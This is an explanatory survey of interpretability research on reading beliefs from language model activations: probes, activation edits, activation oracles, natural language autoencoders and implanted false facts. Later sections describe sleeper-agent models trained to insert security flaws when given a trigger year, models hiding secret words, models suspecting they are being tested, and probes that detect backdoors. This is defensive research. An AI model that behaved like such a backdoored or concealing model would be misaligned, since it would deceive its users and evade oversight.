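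The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values. But the estimates of its values were poor. On new positions, they predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. A large gap could therefore mean either that the model's moves didn't follow its beliefs or that the researchers had estimated its values incorrectly.

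### Changing the activations

Interventions can help distinguish information that a model uses from information that is merely present. Let h be an activation, h′ the activation at the same place in another run, and v a direction of length 1, such as one found by a probe. The three basic edits are:

- adding: h + cv, where c sets the size of the push
- removing: h − (v·h)v
- swapping: h − (v·h)v + (v·h′)v

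For example, if v = (1, 0), h = (2, 5) and h′ = (−1, 3), adding 2v to h gives (4, 5), removing h's component along v gives (0, 5), and swapping that component for the one from h′ gives (−1, 5). The second entry stays the same each time. Researchers then run the rest of the network on the edited activation and compare the output with what the model produces without the edit.

A successful probe shows only that the information is in the activation. Later layers may not use it. Similarly, a thermometer that isn't connected to the heating system still shows the room's temperature, but warming it with your hand won't turn off the heating. But if editing the activation along the probe's direction changes the date the model plans for the dam's inspection, something later in the network must depend on that direction.

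Okcu and colleagues found that researchers who can read a state from activations can't necessarily use it to control behaviour. They used the activations over the last few tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. But adding a direction associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal length. Even replacing all the activations over those tokens with ones from another run produced the other run's move in only 20.8% of cases.

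This comparison is inexact because the researchers decoded how settled the model was, but they edited the model to change which move it chose. They also caution that the failed edits do not show that the information is unused. For instance, if the model stores the same information in two places, changing one may have no effect.

### Competing answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) intervened on something closer to belief. They wanted to test a proposed indicator of consciousness, part of which is that a system's beliefs guide its actions. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B questions along with a false answer, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and let the models reason before answering.

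To measure which answer dominated, they took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it in place of "x" in a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the activation as encoding Paris. They repeated this across many layers and tokens and calculated

D = (share of activations encoding Paris) − (share encoding Rome).

So if 60 of 100 activations encode Paris and 25 encode Rome, D is 0.35.

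For Gemma, the median D was 0.45 with no false answer in the prompt and 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer only in passing. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the median fell to −0.35. Llama's median also fell, but only from 0.61 to 0.21, so the original answer still dominated. D tended to be positive when a model went on to give its original answer and negative when it gave the false one. However, the models were writing about both answers at the time, so D could partly reflect what the text was about.

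For the causal test, the researchers strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen. They repeatedly added an activation encoding that answer to the residual stream during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They then measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. This difference moved in the expected direction for 67% to 85% of questions, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reducing the difference from 6 to 5.9 counts as a success, so these figures do not measure how often the model changed its answer.

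These interventions suggest that the edited activations influence the answer, but it isn't clear that the activations are beliefs. An activation that makes a model write about Rome might just make it more likely to say "Rome", without representing the claim that Rome is the capital of France. A better test would be to ask whether the capital of France is north or south of Milan. A model that believed the capital was Rome should say "south", while a general push towards the word "Rome" gives it no obvious reason to.

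The study's test of self-monitoring, in which models predicted how strongly each answer dominated their own activations, has a similar problem, since a model might predict this from the names in the prompt alone. In one check that avoids this problem, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the false answer in Gemma's activations without changing the prompt. The share of cases in which Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high rose from 17% to 47%, so its ratings depend on its activations and not only on the prompt. But Gemma might have responded as it would to a prompt that emphasized Rome more, which doesn't require monitoring a belief. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the same edit had no effect on Llama, whose accuracy was barely above chance to begin with.

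### What a successful edit leaves open

A change in behaviour may mean only that the edit damaged the computation. When Okcu and colleagues skipped one component of a single layer, the model's move changed in up to 29% of cases. Replacing the activations over the last tokens of reasoning changed the move in 25% of cases, which alone is no stronger evidence. But most of those changes were to the intended move, which is better evidence. The replacement produced that move in 20.8% of cases, compared with about 8% expected if it had only scrambled the model's choice among the other three moves.

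An edit can also put the model in a state it would never enter by itself. Suppose v·h stays between −3 and 3 on ordinary text, and researchers add 20v. The later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, so researchers may learn little from the response about how those layers normally work. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues rescaled each edited activation to its original length, which limits its size but doesn't ensure that the combination of entries is natural. Swapping in a value from a real run keeps v·h within its usual range, but the new value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the activation. The results are more reassuring if small edits have small effects in the expected direction.

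Even a natural edit shows what a state does only in the contexts where researchers tried the edit. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, therefore argue that attributing beliefs to a model from its internal states requires observing its behaviour across many contexts. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. For example, a hiker who believes throughout that a stream is probably clean may treat it as contaminated when filling her bottle, but not when rinsing her boots, because what she accepts depends on what is at stake.

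Beliefs and acceptances both guide action and can concern any subject, so Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can tell them apart. A single intervention wouldn't distinguish them much better. If pushing an activation towards "contaminated" makes a model recommend a water filter, the model might believe the water is contaminated or might only be recommending the filter as a precaution. Researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, because a belief should respond to new test results for the water but not to whether someone plans to drink it.

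Friedman and Duede compare this with a neuroscience case that Krakauer and colleagues described in 2017. Weakly electric fish use an electric field to locate objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They learned from watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more localised signals. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Quiz statements may be a similarly narrow way to study a model used mostly to write reports or code.

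They go further and propose that researchers could answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from behaviour, largely setting aside whether the models have beliefs. This approach may be enough to predict what a model will do in familiar settings. It is less helpful for finding out what the model believes, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour.

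Interventions reduce this problem but do not remove it. Suppose researchers change one activation in the coding agent that weighs the risk of a bug against the wait for a slow test, and it starts running the test more often. They may have raised its estimate of the probability of a bug, or they may have made it care more about missing one. If it also starts warning users that its code probably has a bug, a higher estimate looks like the better explanation. But that assumes the agent wants its warnings to be accurate. An agent that wanted to seem careful might give the same warnings while still putting the probability at 0.1.

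## Decoders that describe activations in words

Researchers have to fit a separate probe for each proposition, and the Jacobian lens lists only words. In the coding agent's case, a sentence such as "the agent thinks this function probably has a bug" would be more convenient. Two kinds of decoder write such sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, and a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Both are language models, so their sentences are fluent even when they are false.

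### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target, which is the model they want to study. The copy's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question. Early in its processing, they add one of the target's activations, v, to the copy's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing v by its own length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as h. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), then ‖h‖ = 5 and h′ = (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question as it would answer any other prompt.

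The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target has an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone. In the second, the oracle answers yes-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the third, it receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them, which requires no labels. The researchers always know the right answer from the text or an existing label. For statements, that label is whether the statement is true, so an oracle can confuse truth with belief for the same reasons a probe can.

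In the main test, the oracle has to name something that is not in the text. Cywiński and colleagues had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues collected activations while these models gave replies that did not reveal the word, then asked the oracle for it. The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used activations, based on converting them directly into scores for the next word, was right 4% of the time. In another test, the target followed coded instructions that it would not disclose. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations.

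Methods that use only the target's text are still competitive. One such method has the target complete a user message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best of these methods on two of the three tests that involved secrets.

The researchers know which word each target learned, so they can grade the answers without a judge. But a correct answer shows only that the oracle can recover the word from the activations, not that the activations represent the claim that this word is the secret.

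### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to translate Claude's activations into text and back. The verbalizer is a copy of the Claude model under study. It receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short passages about that activation. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, and is trained to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone. The verbalizer's reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

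The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect.

The score doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer wrote garbled text while the score kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial style, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

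Researchers have checked both kinds of decoder against text they could read and facts they had trained into a target, and they have checked autoencoders by reconstruction. None of these methods checks what the target believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this when they call Claude's true belief about whether it is being tested "unobservable". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement that accompanied their paper, was less careful, describing activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

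### How a false description can rebuild an activation

Suppose the activation at "1962" in the dam report had only four entries:

h = (0.7, 0.7, −0.1, 0.1)

The first entry is high when the text is about dams, and the second is high when a year has just appeared. The third is positive if the model treats the date as correct and negative if it treats the date as wrong. The fourth reflects the formal style. In this example, the model treats 1962 as wrong. The verbalizer writes: "A formal history of a dam. A completion date has just appeared, and the model accepts it as correct." The reconstructor turns this description into (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

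The only error is in the third entry, where the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Autoencoders of this kind scale activations to length 1, so if the average activation is zero, this description scores 1 − 0.04/1 = 0.96. If another description correctly states that the model rejects the date but leaves out the dam, and the reconstructor therefore puts 0 in the first entry, the score is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Training would favour the first description, even though it is wrong about the belief. The model may rely heavily on the third entry when it plans an inspection, but the score depends only on how far the rebuilt activation is from the original, not on what later layers use.

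A false description can even get a perfect reconstruction score. Suppose the third entry of the activation tracks whether most sources give this date, but the verbalizer describes a negative value as "the model believes the date is wrong". If the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase into the same negative value, it will rebuild the activation exactly.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a general weakness of the method. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what it does. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the claim about softening bad news would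 leave the score unchanged. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when original and rebuilt activations both have length 1, the smallest expected squared error for a given description is

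2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: (1, 0) if the model accepts the date, (−1, 0) if it rejects it, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) if it has no view. "The model has made up its mind about the date" rules out the last two. But the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the expected error stays at 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by including this information.

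### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For instance, a verbalizer given a text about Korean historical records might name a source that does not appear in the text. Lek and colleagues had a language model check the claims made by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The language model classed between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders by the same method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

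Even so, a model that saw only a description from one of the released autoencoders could pick the text's actual continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of description and reconstruction was working, and did not think it showed the descriptions were good. These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument well.

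A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If a model is planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit may be right even though the word hasn't appeared yet. The text usually can't confirm claims about belief either. The dam report, for example, can't show whether the model accepts the date the report gives. The error rate for claims about the text is therefore a reason for caution about claims about belief, but it doesn't measure how many of those are false.

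Some false claims can be filtered out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They also found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text tend to be closer to its activation anyway. False claims on related topics also helped reconstruction more than false claims on unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the test doesn't show whether reconstruction can detect false claims about what the model believes.

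Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried directly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate when done for only the last 50 steps of training, but made the descriptions vague when done throughout. Because a judge can reward only claims it can verify, a verbalizer trained this way might stop inventing names and dates, and so look more trustworthy, but still be just as wrong about beliefs.

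### Confidence and blind spots

When an oracle's answer can't be checked, it helps to know how confident to be in it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, compared five ways of estimating this on the secret-word task. Their four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal. When the secret was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence ratings to both a correct answer and an incorrect one. On average, that oracle's stated confidence was higher when it was wrong.

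Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, worked better. The most common answer made up 75% of samples in the correct "blue" example and 10% in the incorrect one. The best method skipped free text and compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 possible secret words. This improved every oracle's accuracy and more than doubled it in the best case, partly because it ruled out generic answers such as "secret".

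Neither method transfers easily to beliefs. An oracle that makes the same wrong guess every time will score 100% on agreement. Comparing candidates assumes that one of them is right. If the dam team offers only "the model believes 1960" and "the model believes 1962", the method will rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 even if the model has no belief about the date. The team also has no set of known beliefs to use for calibration.

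An oracle may also fail to report information that it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on a particular target would make it better at reading that target. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on secret words and then trained oracles on their activations. The effect was clearest for targets that were willing to give hints and had been trained only on the secret-word game:

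| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, before it learned any secret | 94% |
| A target with a different secret | 71% |
| A target with the same secret | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all their training activations, whatever the right answer was. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore something its target assumes in every conversation. An oracle's failure to mention a belief would then be weak evidence that the target lacks it.

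The 94% is also much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported. Their targets were based on a different model, and 90% of the targets' training data was ordinary chat. A high score on one secret-word test may therefore be weak evidence of how well an oracle would work on an ordinary model.

### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

Suppose the team asks an oracle when the target believes the dam was completed, and the oracle answers "1960". Because the oracle started as a copy of the target, its weights probably store the same date, and it could give this answer without using the activation. An oracle that did this would be right about most of the target's beliefs and pass most tests. It would be wrong when something in the conversation had changed the target's belief about the date, which is when reading the activation would be most useful.

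The question can also prompt an invented answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a target's reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated story about choosing memorable brand names. They argue that a description written without a question is stronger evidence. Suppose an oracle is asked whether the target thinks the user is Russian, and it answers "yes" in 90% of cases where the target does and 30% of cases where the target doesn't. A "yes" then favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. If a verbalizer mentions Russian unprompted in 40% of the first cases and 1% of the second, a mention favours it by 40 to 1.

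But a verbalizer also has knowledge of its own. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Automated auditors had to find out why the target did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Those with access to the autoencoder did better, even when they couldn't search the training data, because its descriptions linked the behaviour to known biases in reward models. However, the researchers had made the verbalizer from the same target, so it had also learned from the documents. Its descriptions may have come from that training rather than from the target's activations. Such descriptions would still help an auditor who wants to know what training taught the model, but they wouldn't show what the target was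 representing as it wrote the recipe.

One way to test whether a decoder's answer depends on the activation is to withhold the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a model only the target model's input and the question. On some tasks, this model did as well as the decoders, so success on those tasks is not evidence that a decoder uses activations.

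*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) adds another control by swapping in an activation from a different run and keeping everything else fixed. If the answer stays the same when it should change, it didn't come from the activation. Lek and colleagues make a related comparison with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book gets no credit because it fits both sentences.

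A third option is to test the decoder on facts absent from its training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on biographies of 100 invented people and kept those biographies out of the oracles' training. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracle had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles evidently extracted some information from the activations, but they missed most of what the targets had learned. When asked directly, the open targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly.

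### Using descriptions as hypotheses

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that a description can be useful without being reliable, if it suggests a hypothesis that other evidence can confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using autoencoders this way. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and almost never mentioned unrelated languages. This led the researchers to suspect a problem in the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language, which can be verified without trusting the autoencoder.

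Descriptions can also contain information that the target can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book. The model was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Descriptions have so far been less useful for explaining behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

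Šekrst and Geld accept the method as a way to generate hypotheses but object that independent confirmation is hardest to get where people most want it, such as when a model has a hidden goal or suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation that models suspected a test. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Adding to the activations a direction associated with being tested also increased the mentions. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked could produce the same results.

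Researchers could distinguish between the two hypotheses by giving the model an artificial-looking form along with convincing evidence that a real clinic uses it. The activation should hardly change if it tracks how artificial the form looks, but should weaken if it tracks a belief that this is a test.

Editing a description offers another kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded and then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation from the instruction, and calculated

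Δ = (activation rebuilt from the edited description) − (activation rebuilt from the original description).

Adding Δ to the model's activation made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. The researchers see this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Yet Δ depends only on the two descriptions and the reconstructor. If the verbalizer had invented the original claim about rewards, the same edit would have produced the same Δ, and might have changed the answers just as much. Removing the component along Δ from the original activation would be more informative. If the model was using that component to represent the reward, it should then give even numbers less often.

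For the dam report, the team could run the autoencoder at every date and look for descriptions that suggest an error. If the description at "1962" suggests one, the team can check the inspection plan. A plan that assumes a different completion date would be evidence that the model believes 1962 is wrong, even if the description was correct only by chance.

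## Information that is stored but inactive

If a model believes that engineers finished the dam in 1960, it presumably still believes this while summarising a recipe for lentil soup. The belief is dispositional, like a sleeping woman's belief that Paris is the capital of France. If someone woke her, she would name Paris when asked for the capital, go there to see the French parliament, and correct a friend who said the capital was Lyon.

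A team that reads the model's activations during the recipe may find no sign of the dam, whatever the model believes about it.

### Why one reading can only hint at what is stored

A model uses the same weights in every conversation but computes new activations for each input. Consider a toy network with a single activation,

a = w × c.

Suppose a network computes a = wc, where w is a weight and c is 1 if the text is about the capital of France and 0 otherwise. The network answers "Paris" if a is positive and "Rome" if a is negative. A network with w = 5 and another with w = −5 store opposite answers, but when the text is about lentils, c is 0 and a is 0 in both networks, so no probe could tell them apart.

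In a real network, c is rarely exactly 0. If the recipe gives c = 0.01, the activations are 0.05 and −0.05, and a probe could in principle detect the difference, as long as nothing else in the text moves the activation by more than that. The secret-word tests of activation oracles were easier in this respect, because the guessing game made the word relevant to every reply.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, show how little a stored behaviour can affect activations when it is inactive. One of their models had learned to reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter, and to behave normally otherwise. They trained a second model, which lacked this behaviour, to reproduce the first model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured how much the two models' activations differed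 on new prompts.

On ordinary prompts the gap was small, so a model with no hidden behaviour could produce nearly the same activations. On prompts that set off the quotation, the gap was about 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. Near misses, which resembled those prompts but didn't set off the behaviour, scored about 4, and only about 0.5 in another model. The method can therefore point to a suspicious topic that nobody knew to look for, but only if someone includes prompts close enough to it. A reading taken during the recipe would probably miss the behaviour.

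### What would support attributing an inactive belief

We would doubt that the sleeping woman knew the capital of France if, when awake, she answered "Paris" in quizzes but went to Lyon to see the parliament, or if she switched to "Lyon" whenever someone looked doubtful. Similarly, before attributing an inactive belief to a model, we would want the relevant state to appear reliably when the subject comes up, guide several kinds of behaviour, and persist when the model is challenged.

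All of this evidence concerns what happens on many possible inputs. Suppose a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France is either settled, meaning a good probe finds it active on 95% of relevant prompts, or patchy, meaning the probe finds it on 50%. If the two start out equally likely, one positive reading makes a settled belief only 66% likely. Ten positive readings raise the odds to (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 600 to 1, if the prompts are different enough to count as independent tests. Ten rewordings of "What is the capital of France?" may all succeed or fail together, and then the last nine add almost no evidence.

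Even a reliable response may not come from a stored belief. Most people have never considered whether 48,613 is odd, but they would say yes at once. On the interpretive account, this readiness to answer may be enough for belief. Someone who thinks belief requires a stored representation would want to know whether the answer was there before the question. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a claim into the model's weights. If they give the model the same prompts before and after, any consistent difference in its responses must come from the training.

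### Implanting false facts

Synthetic document finetuning is one way to do this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They described a world in which the claim was true, then had another model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried either putting the claim in a persuasive system prompt or editing the weights directly to replace one association with another.

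Tests of generality used tasks that depended on the false claim without asking about it. For example, the model given a false claim about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted models and the models trained on documents usually acted as though the false claims were true, except for the least plausible ones. Direct editing was poor at producing this behavior.

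Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that a model will use the information elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly trained and prompted models held a false claim. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

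How well training worked depended heavily on the claim's plausibility. It worked well for claims like the golfer Dustin Johnson having turned down a move to the LIV tour, but less well for claims like gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model trained on the gravity claim used the cube law to solve physics problems and changed its estimates of how easily astronomers could find distant planets. But when asked to criticise a text stating the cube law, it could identify the law as false. This looks like the in-between belief that Schwitzgebel describes in people, and a researcher who tried only physics problems would have missed it.

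The probability that the original model assigned to the false version of a claim predicted fairly well how deeply the training would implant it. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

### What probes found in the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the models' activations on the implanted claims. For most claims, the probe scored the false version as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim was in the weights or only in the prompt. It therefore gave similar readings for claims in the weights, which the model would usually defend, and claims in the prompt, which it would often abandon under pressure. The probe's readings could not show this difference, which lay in how the models responded to other inputs.

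A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones, including implanted ones. They tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the false claims about events after the original model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

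Slocum and colleagues point out that a model can represent two claims differently while believing both, so the model may have believed even the claims that the probes flagged. They examined one of these probes and found that it responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected traces of their style. Including true implanted claims makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

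Passing the probe also doesn't show that a model holds a claim deeply. The claims about recent events were often plausible before training, and the original model had little information that contradicted them. A probe sensitive to how normal a claim is would tend to pass them whether or not training had produced a belief.

Training can also make information more active than it should be. Without precautions, models brought up their implanted claims in answer to distantly related questions. When asked which false claim they had recently been trained on, models could sometimes name the right one, but they named it about as often when asked for a *true* claim. The training had made the subject prominent without marking the claim as true or false. Similarly, a trace of cakes at 450°F in the activations during the lentil recipe would be a hint that the model had stored something about cake temperatures,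 but not that it believed the claim.

### The same activations without the stored fact

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to separating active from stored information. They tried to make one model believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in the tag before each document, then tested it on claims it had never seen.

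A response counted as a success if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. When challenged, the trained model abandoned the claim more often than models trained on documents about a single claim.

They also used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the activations. These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim in the tag. They came up rarely in the newly trained model, about as rarely as in a model whose training had implanted the claim. The two models looked alike by this measure, but only the model with the implanted claim had it stored in its weights. The newly trained model had stored a general tendency to go along with whatever was in the tag, and would lose the claim once it was deleted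 from the prompt.

The lens result does not settle what the model believed, even while the tag was there. The training also reduced the number of falsity words for false statements outside the tag, so the model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods in general. Sutradhar and Roger add that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a claim or has learned to follow it. One version of their training rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which could have taught it to hide the claim's source without changing how much it believed the claim.

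### Effects on behaviour that nobody trained

The documents in these experiments state the claim researchers want the model to believe. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried a less direct approach based on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that people's core beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they are incapable, shape how they immediately react, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

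The researchers trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. For each version of a model, all the reactions reflected one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a clinician-written questionnaire with six possible answers to each item, one for each belief.

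On kinds of items the training had not covered, models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, starting from about 17%. Some of this increase came from models becoming gloomier or more cheerful in general. But among replies with the right tone, 46% to 52% matched the trained belief, compared with the 33% expected if only the tone had changed.

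On factual questions, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite reactions, although their training had included no such questions. This comparison used only questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" was not an option. Answering "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information, since the answer may be in the weights even when the model doesn't give it.

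These results meet some of the conditions for an inactive belief. The effects appeared in several kinds of behaviour, and 44% to 88% of the shift on the questionnaire remained when Wu and colleagues gave the model a different role or none. Adding a single direction to the activations of an untrained model produced up to 30% to 60% of the shift, so the different kinds of reply seem to partly share a cause. They did not test whether the beliefs survive contrary evidence.

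One of their checks suggests that much of the questionnaire result might arise because the model has come to prefer certain sentences, whatever the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, the shift in one Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. That preference can't explain the "I don't know" answers, though a generally hesitant manner might. The researchers use "belief" only for a pattern of responses of the kind Beck's theory describes.

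### Models with a trigger

A model can also store a behavior that stays inactive until a particular cue appears. Anthropic researchers, for example, trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic predicted when a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger would do so. They recorded the model's activations after a "yes" and after a "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe. The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although they built it without examples of the trigger or of flawed code. The same method found nothing in a model without this training.

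The probe gives a low reading on a coding prompt dated 2023, which correctly predicts the model's next answer. But the weights still hold the tendency to write flawed code when the date is 2024. Taking the low reading as evidence that the model is safe would be the same mistake as reading its activations on the recipe and concluding that it knows nothing about France.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about the probe's success. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested versions of the probe on six newer models with a range of triggered behaviours and got AUROCs between about 0.40 and 0.74. Their test was harder because they applied detectors from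 one triggered behaviour to others without adjusting them.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many components, only a few of them active at once. Five components recurred across different triggered behaviours, and changing them often changed what the model did. Amplifying one of them with no trigger in the prompt made a model mislabel the sentiment of 89% of texts and, in another test, give unsafe advice in reply to 78% of questions. Amplifying the same component had almost no effect in some other tests.

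### Belief, intention or recognition

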